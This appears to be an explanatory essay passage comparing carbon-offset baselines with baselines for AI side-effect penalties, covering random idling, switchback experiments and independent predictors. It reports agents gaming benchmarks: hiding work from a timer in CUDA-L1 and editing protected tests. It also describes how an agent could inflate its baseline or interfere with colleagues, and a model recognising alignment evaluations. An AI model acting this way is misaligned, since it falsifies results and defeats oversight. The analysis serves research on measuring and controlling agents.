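The difference is clearest when an agent does some good. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the chemical plant's controller discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. An offset developer could try to earn credits for the capture, but an impact penalty may discourage it because it departs from the baseline.

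Some penalties deduct reward for damage as well as returning it for repair. In *SafeLife 1.0*, the simple starting-state penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's reward when a cell changes from its starting value, and returns that amount if the agent resets the cell. An agent therefore gains nothing overall by damaging a cell and then repairing it, whereas refrigerant operators earned credits for destroying waste without first paying for generating it. But the penalty also gives the agent a reason to reverse changes it didn't cause.

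The offset failures recur much more directly when an AI agent earns its score by beating a baseline. Such scoring is common in tests where agents rewrite code to make it faster. The score is the running time of the reference code divided by that of the new code, so slower reference code raises the score.

- **Weak starting code:** *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports a program that ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting file but only 2.03 times as fast as an honest baseline. It also cites a result from the company Sakana AI that fell from 3.13 to 1.49 under a fairer comparison, with no change to the code.
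- **Weak expert code:** *KernelShift* (2026) found that agents made smaller gains where the expert reference was stronger, across 79 programs (rank correlation −0.69). In one case the expert version was only 1.3 times as fast as basic code, and agents beat it by a median factor of 6.

In these examples, people set the favorable baseline and the agents only benefited from it. A trained model can also falsify the result that is compared with the baseline. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of 250 programs written by a model in training moved work to a part of the chip's schedule that the timer didn't monitor, which made them seem faster than they were. The apparent overall speed-up reached 18-fold. This corresponds to an offset project that understates its actual emissions and leaves the baseline unchanged.

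Slowing the reference code would raise the score just as well, so test builders have reason to keep an agent's code away from it. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, for example, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reject solutions that contain prohibited code patterns and protect against programs that reuse the reference's outputs.

Small simulated worlds have another advantage over forests. A designer can calculate the baseline exactly by rerunning the world with the agent doing nothing, which is impossible with a forest. *SafeLife 1.0* allows full simulations for scoring an agent's side effects but not for training, where the agent would have to learn its own approximation. Even an exact rerun may not resolve every problem with baselines. *AutoTuneBench* found that the same program could pass on one machine and fail on another of the same model, although each machine had its own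 baseline.

Interference and undoing have no close counterpart in offsets, because they come from rewarding an agent for staying near its baseline, whereas a forest developer earns more by moving away from it. An agent that takes a diner's sushi is at fault for stopping someone else from changing the world, but buyers of forest credits pay developers to prevent other people's changes. No offset scheme pays a landowner to return a forest to its baseline. An owner who later cuts down credited trees might seem to be undoing the project's effect, but the motive would be the value of the timber or the land.

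## Which checks on baselines an AI system could use

A developer could adapt each of the main checks on forest baselines to an AI agent. Nobody appears to have published a test of these checks on the baseline of a side-effect penalty, though researchers have used similar methods to study other things about agents.

### Testing the forecast while the agent is idle

Suppose an agent works in a company's shared folder, where people also edit files. It is penalized 1 point for every changed file beyond the number predicted to change without it. To test the predictor, the developer stops the agent for an hour and compares the forecast with the number of files that change. Rau and colleagues ran a similar test on forests that had no offset project, comparing forecasts with what happened there.

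If the predictor forecasts that 12 files will change in an hour when the agent is idle and only 4 do, the baseline is 8 too high. In an hour when the agent is working, colleagues might change 4 files while the agent changes 8 that it had no reason to touch. The total matches the forecast of 12, so the agent gets no penalty for its 8 changes.

A single idle hour could be unusual. If the number of changed files has a standard deviation of 2 from hour to hour, the average of 16 independent idle hours has a standard error of 2/√16, or 0.5. A baseline error of 8 files would be obvious after far fewer hours, but an error of 1 file would be barely distinguishable from chance even after all 16.

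The choice of idle hours also affects the baseline. Suppose colleagues change 20 files an hour while closing the monthly accounts and 4 an hour otherwise. If half of the idle hours fall during the closing, the idle average is 12, again 8 too high for an ordinary hour. An agent that could choose its own idle hours could inflate its baseline, much as forest project developers could by choosing a reference area under heavy deforestation pressure.

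An agent that supplies its own forecasts could be honest about the hours when it knows it will be idle and inflate the rest. The developer should therefore pick the idle hours at random and record the forecast before anyone, including the agent, knows whether the agent will run. The test also needs a complete log of changes and a way to stop any jobs the agent has left running.

A predictor can pass this test on average and still make errors that the agent can exploit. Suppose it expects 6 changes in one subfolder and 2 in another, when the true figures are 2 and 6. The total is right, but if the developer calculates the penalty separately for each subfolder, the agent can change 4 files in the first one without adding to its penalty. Checking each subfolder separately would reveal the errors, but rarely used ones might take many more idle hours to check.

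### Idling the agent at random

Random idling is much more practical for AI developers than for forest programs. A developer can stop an agent for an hour at random, restart it and repeat this hundreds of times, using the idle hours as an experimental control group. Suspending a forest project for an hour would reveal nothing, because its effects take years to appear. The closest equivalent in the offset record came about by accident, when two refrigerant plants had periods when they could not earn credits.

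If a coin flip decides which hours the agent works, the developer can estimate its average effect without a predictor. If 12 files change in an average working hour and 4 in an average idle hour, the agent's average effect is 8 more changed files per hour. The agent can't use what it knows about the coming hour to skew this estimate, because it doesn't choose when to idle. Random idling can therefore prevent a form of adverse selection that placebo tests on forests can't detect.

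The start signal that Armstrong and Levinstein imagined also depended on chance. But they wanted the AI to be almost certain to start, since it only had to estimate what would happen if it didn't, whereas an experiment needs the agent to be off fairly often. They also suggested sealing the AI in a box so that people couldn't see whether it was active. That would help in an experiment, because colleagues who know the agent is off might postpone their own work or do the agent's, and either would distort the baseline.

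The coin flip can also apply to single actions. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomized what happened at many points within each run of an agent. In one test, a customer-service agent proposed steps such as cancelling an order, and a coin flip decided whether each step went ahead directly or was reviewed first. Review made success more likely for several kinds of order handling. In another test, a coin flip decided whether a coding agent received hostile or neutral feedback after a failed attempt. In some situations, hostile feedback made the agent more likely to edit tests it was supposed to leave alone.

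To measure side effects, a developer could randomly skip actions instead of reviewing them, and count damage instead of successes. The developer could then use the same statistics to estimate what one action changes if the agent does nothing afterwards, which is what an inaction rollout simulates. The developer could also compare acting throughout with never acting, as the inaction baseline does. But if a coin flip decides whether to skip each of ten actions, the agent will skip all ten in only one run out of 1,024 on average. Sawarni and colleagues handle such rare sequences with a statistical model, which requires assumptions beyond the randomization, so it would be simpler to idle the agent for whole runs.

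A control group gives only averages, but a penalty requires a baseline for each occasion. If the agent causes 8 extra changes per hour in half of its working hours and prevents 8 per hour in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affected every hour. Random idling would therefore be more useful for checking a predictor of the baseline than for replacing it.

### Letting somebody else calculate the baseline

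Armstrong and Levinstein worried that an AI calculating its own penalty might modify the part of itself that makes the estimates, or the processing that feeds data into that part. Verra's newer forest rules address a similar problem by having outside data providers forecast deforestation.

An agent's baseline could come from a separate prediction model run by people with no stake in the agent's score. The agent must not be able to alter the model, its training data or its inputs. The people running the model would need access to the logs of the company using the agent, including records from before the agent arrived or from randomly chosen hours when it was idle. They also shouldn't depend on the agent's developer for their next contract, the way carbon auditors depend on the project developers they audit.

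An impact measure also needs a fixed definition of "doing nothing". *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes writing a safe default for each type of action into a contract. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed deletion. The operator can't switch to a default that makes an action look better after seeing what the action would cost.

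An independent predictor may still have less information than the agent. If the agent has access to a calendar showing that everyone is away on Friday, but the predictor's forecast is still 4 changes an hour, the agent can change 4 files an hour without a penalty. A landowner who knows that a forest is safe has the same advantage. Using a second copy of the agent's model as the predictor would narrow this gap, but the two copies would probably make many of the same mistakes.

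### Comparing with places where no agent ran

Researchers have already made after-the-fact comparisons for coding agents. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied 518 open-source software projects that had started accepting code from agents. They matched these by programming language and activity over the previous six months with projects that had no recorded agent contributions, then compared how the two groups changed.

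Suppose automated checks give 100 warnings of possible flaws in each of two projects. After one project adopts an agent, its count rises to 130, while the other's rises to 110. The second project's count is an estimate of what the first would have reached without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is 130/110, an increase of about 18%. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar increase in such warnings, and an increase of about 39% in a measure of how hard the code is to follow.

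In projects that had already used AI editing tools, the code was significantly more complex than expected two months before the first recorded agent contribution. Earlier, unlabelled use of agents might explain this, but so might a difference between these projects and their comparison projects that the matching missed. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences concerning, though they don't see a sustained trend before adoption. Good matches may also have been scarce, since the 117 projects with earlier AI tools had only 73 comparison projects.

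Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data in *A Few Pages of Markdown*. They found that among projects with no earlier AI tools, complexity rose by 53% where the team had stored no instructions for AI tools alongside the code, and by 27% where it had. The instructions may have helped, but more disciplined teams may also be more likely to write them. If so, a comparison that ignores discipline could attribute the effects of a team's habits to the agent.

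A developer could instead compare the agent with people doing similar work in the same place. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) does this with 33,596 proposed code changes from five commercial agents and 4,027 from people, and follows the accepted changes for 90 days. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from people, so a side-effect estimate for one agent may not apply to another. Comparing an agent with people makes sense if a person would otherwise have done the job. But the people in this study were working on code that agents were also changing, so their results don't show what the projects would have looked like without agents.

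### Being cautious without rewarding interference

Setting a baseline below the best estimate, as some carbon programs do, can make an agent behave worse. Suppose colleagues change 4 files an hour and the designer sets the baseline at 3 to be safe. An agent that does nothing then loses 1 point an hour for its colleagues' work, and it could avoid the loss by stopping a colleague from saving a file.

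It would be safer to correct the forecast by the error found in idle hours and to be cautious when estimating the harm from the agent's actions instead. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* describes such a system. The agent starts with a harm budget, and for each action the software subtracts a high estimate of the harm it could add compared with the safe default. With a budget of 100, an action that might add up to 30 leaves 70. If the next might add up to 80, the software blocks it, substitutes the default or asks a person.

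The agent incurs no charge for taking the default, so it can't reduce its charges by interfering with other people. It gets no credit for actions that reduce risk, so it can't gain by creating a problem and then fixing it, as some refrigerant operators did. It also gets no credit for closing a door that it left open. The paper shows how to base charges on the running total of the agent's exposure, so that splitting a large action into small ones doesn't lower the total charge, provided the records connect all the pieces.

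The paper proves that the total harm will probably stay within the budget if the high estimates are reliable for the actions the agent actually picks. It acknowledges that some standard ways of calibrating the estimates generally fail when the agent's choices depend on those estimates. The paper reports no experiments.

### Where idling gives the wrong answer

An agent's effects can continue after it stops. Suppose an agent causes 8 extra changes in each hour it works, and colleagues make 3 more in the following hour to repair what it did. If a coin flip decides each hour whether the agent works, about half of the working hours and half of the idle hours follow a working hour, so the repairs raise both averages by 1.5. The difference between the averages is still 8, although running the agent all the time would cause 11 extra changes an hour.

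Statisticians call this kind of on-and-off trial a switchback experiment. The usual remedy is to discard the results for a while after each switch. In this example, dropping the first hour after every switch gives the correct answer of 11 but wastes half the data. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that without such a gap, under its model, halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods, compared with four times as many in an ordinary experiment. Longer blocks of working and idle time would waste less data but leave fewer coin flips to learn from.

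Idle periods, however long, cannot provide a baseline for an irreversible action. If the agent deletes an archive on Monday, the archive is still missing in every later idle hour. The developer would need separate copies of the folder, some of which the agent never touches, or a simulated office in which mistakes do no harm. But the agent may behave differently in a test than in use. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

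One-off deployments cause a similar difficulty. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) points out that the precision of a switchback experiment depends on how many times the experimenter assigns the treatment. If an agent moves a company's records to a new system only once, the experimenter can assign the treatment only once. A developer with many customers could randomize which of them get the agent first, but that would show the average effect across companies, not the effect at any one of them.

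Other agents can also distort the control group. Suppose a second agent makes 6 of the 8 changes whenever the first is idle. There are then 10 changes in the idle hours and 12 in the working hours, so the first agent seems to cause only 2. If each agent would delete the same archive when the other is idle, idling just one makes no difference and both look harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together, and Sawarni and colleagues' method assumes that separate runs don't affect one another. If one organization controls all the agents, it can solve this by idling them all at once.

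Random idling also requires that idling be safe. The default that Krakovna and colleagues use as a baseline is only calculated, so it can turn out badly without hurting anyone. Random idling carries out the default, so it can't be used for an agent driving a car alone.

Even when idling is safe, it takes up working time. A developer who wants 16 idle hours and can spare the agent for a tenth of the time must spread them over 160 hours. The people who rely on the agent may also avoid the experiment. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) randomly allowed or banned AI tools on more than 800 programming tasks to measure how much time the tools saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

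METR concluded that its results were unreliable and probably understated the benefit of AI, because the missing tasks were often those where AI would have helped most. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. A company could make random idling harder to avoid by enforcing it in software, but employees might then save their own related work for the hours when the agent is running. Fewer changes than normal would happen during the idle hours, and the developer would wrongly attribute the postponed changes to the agent.
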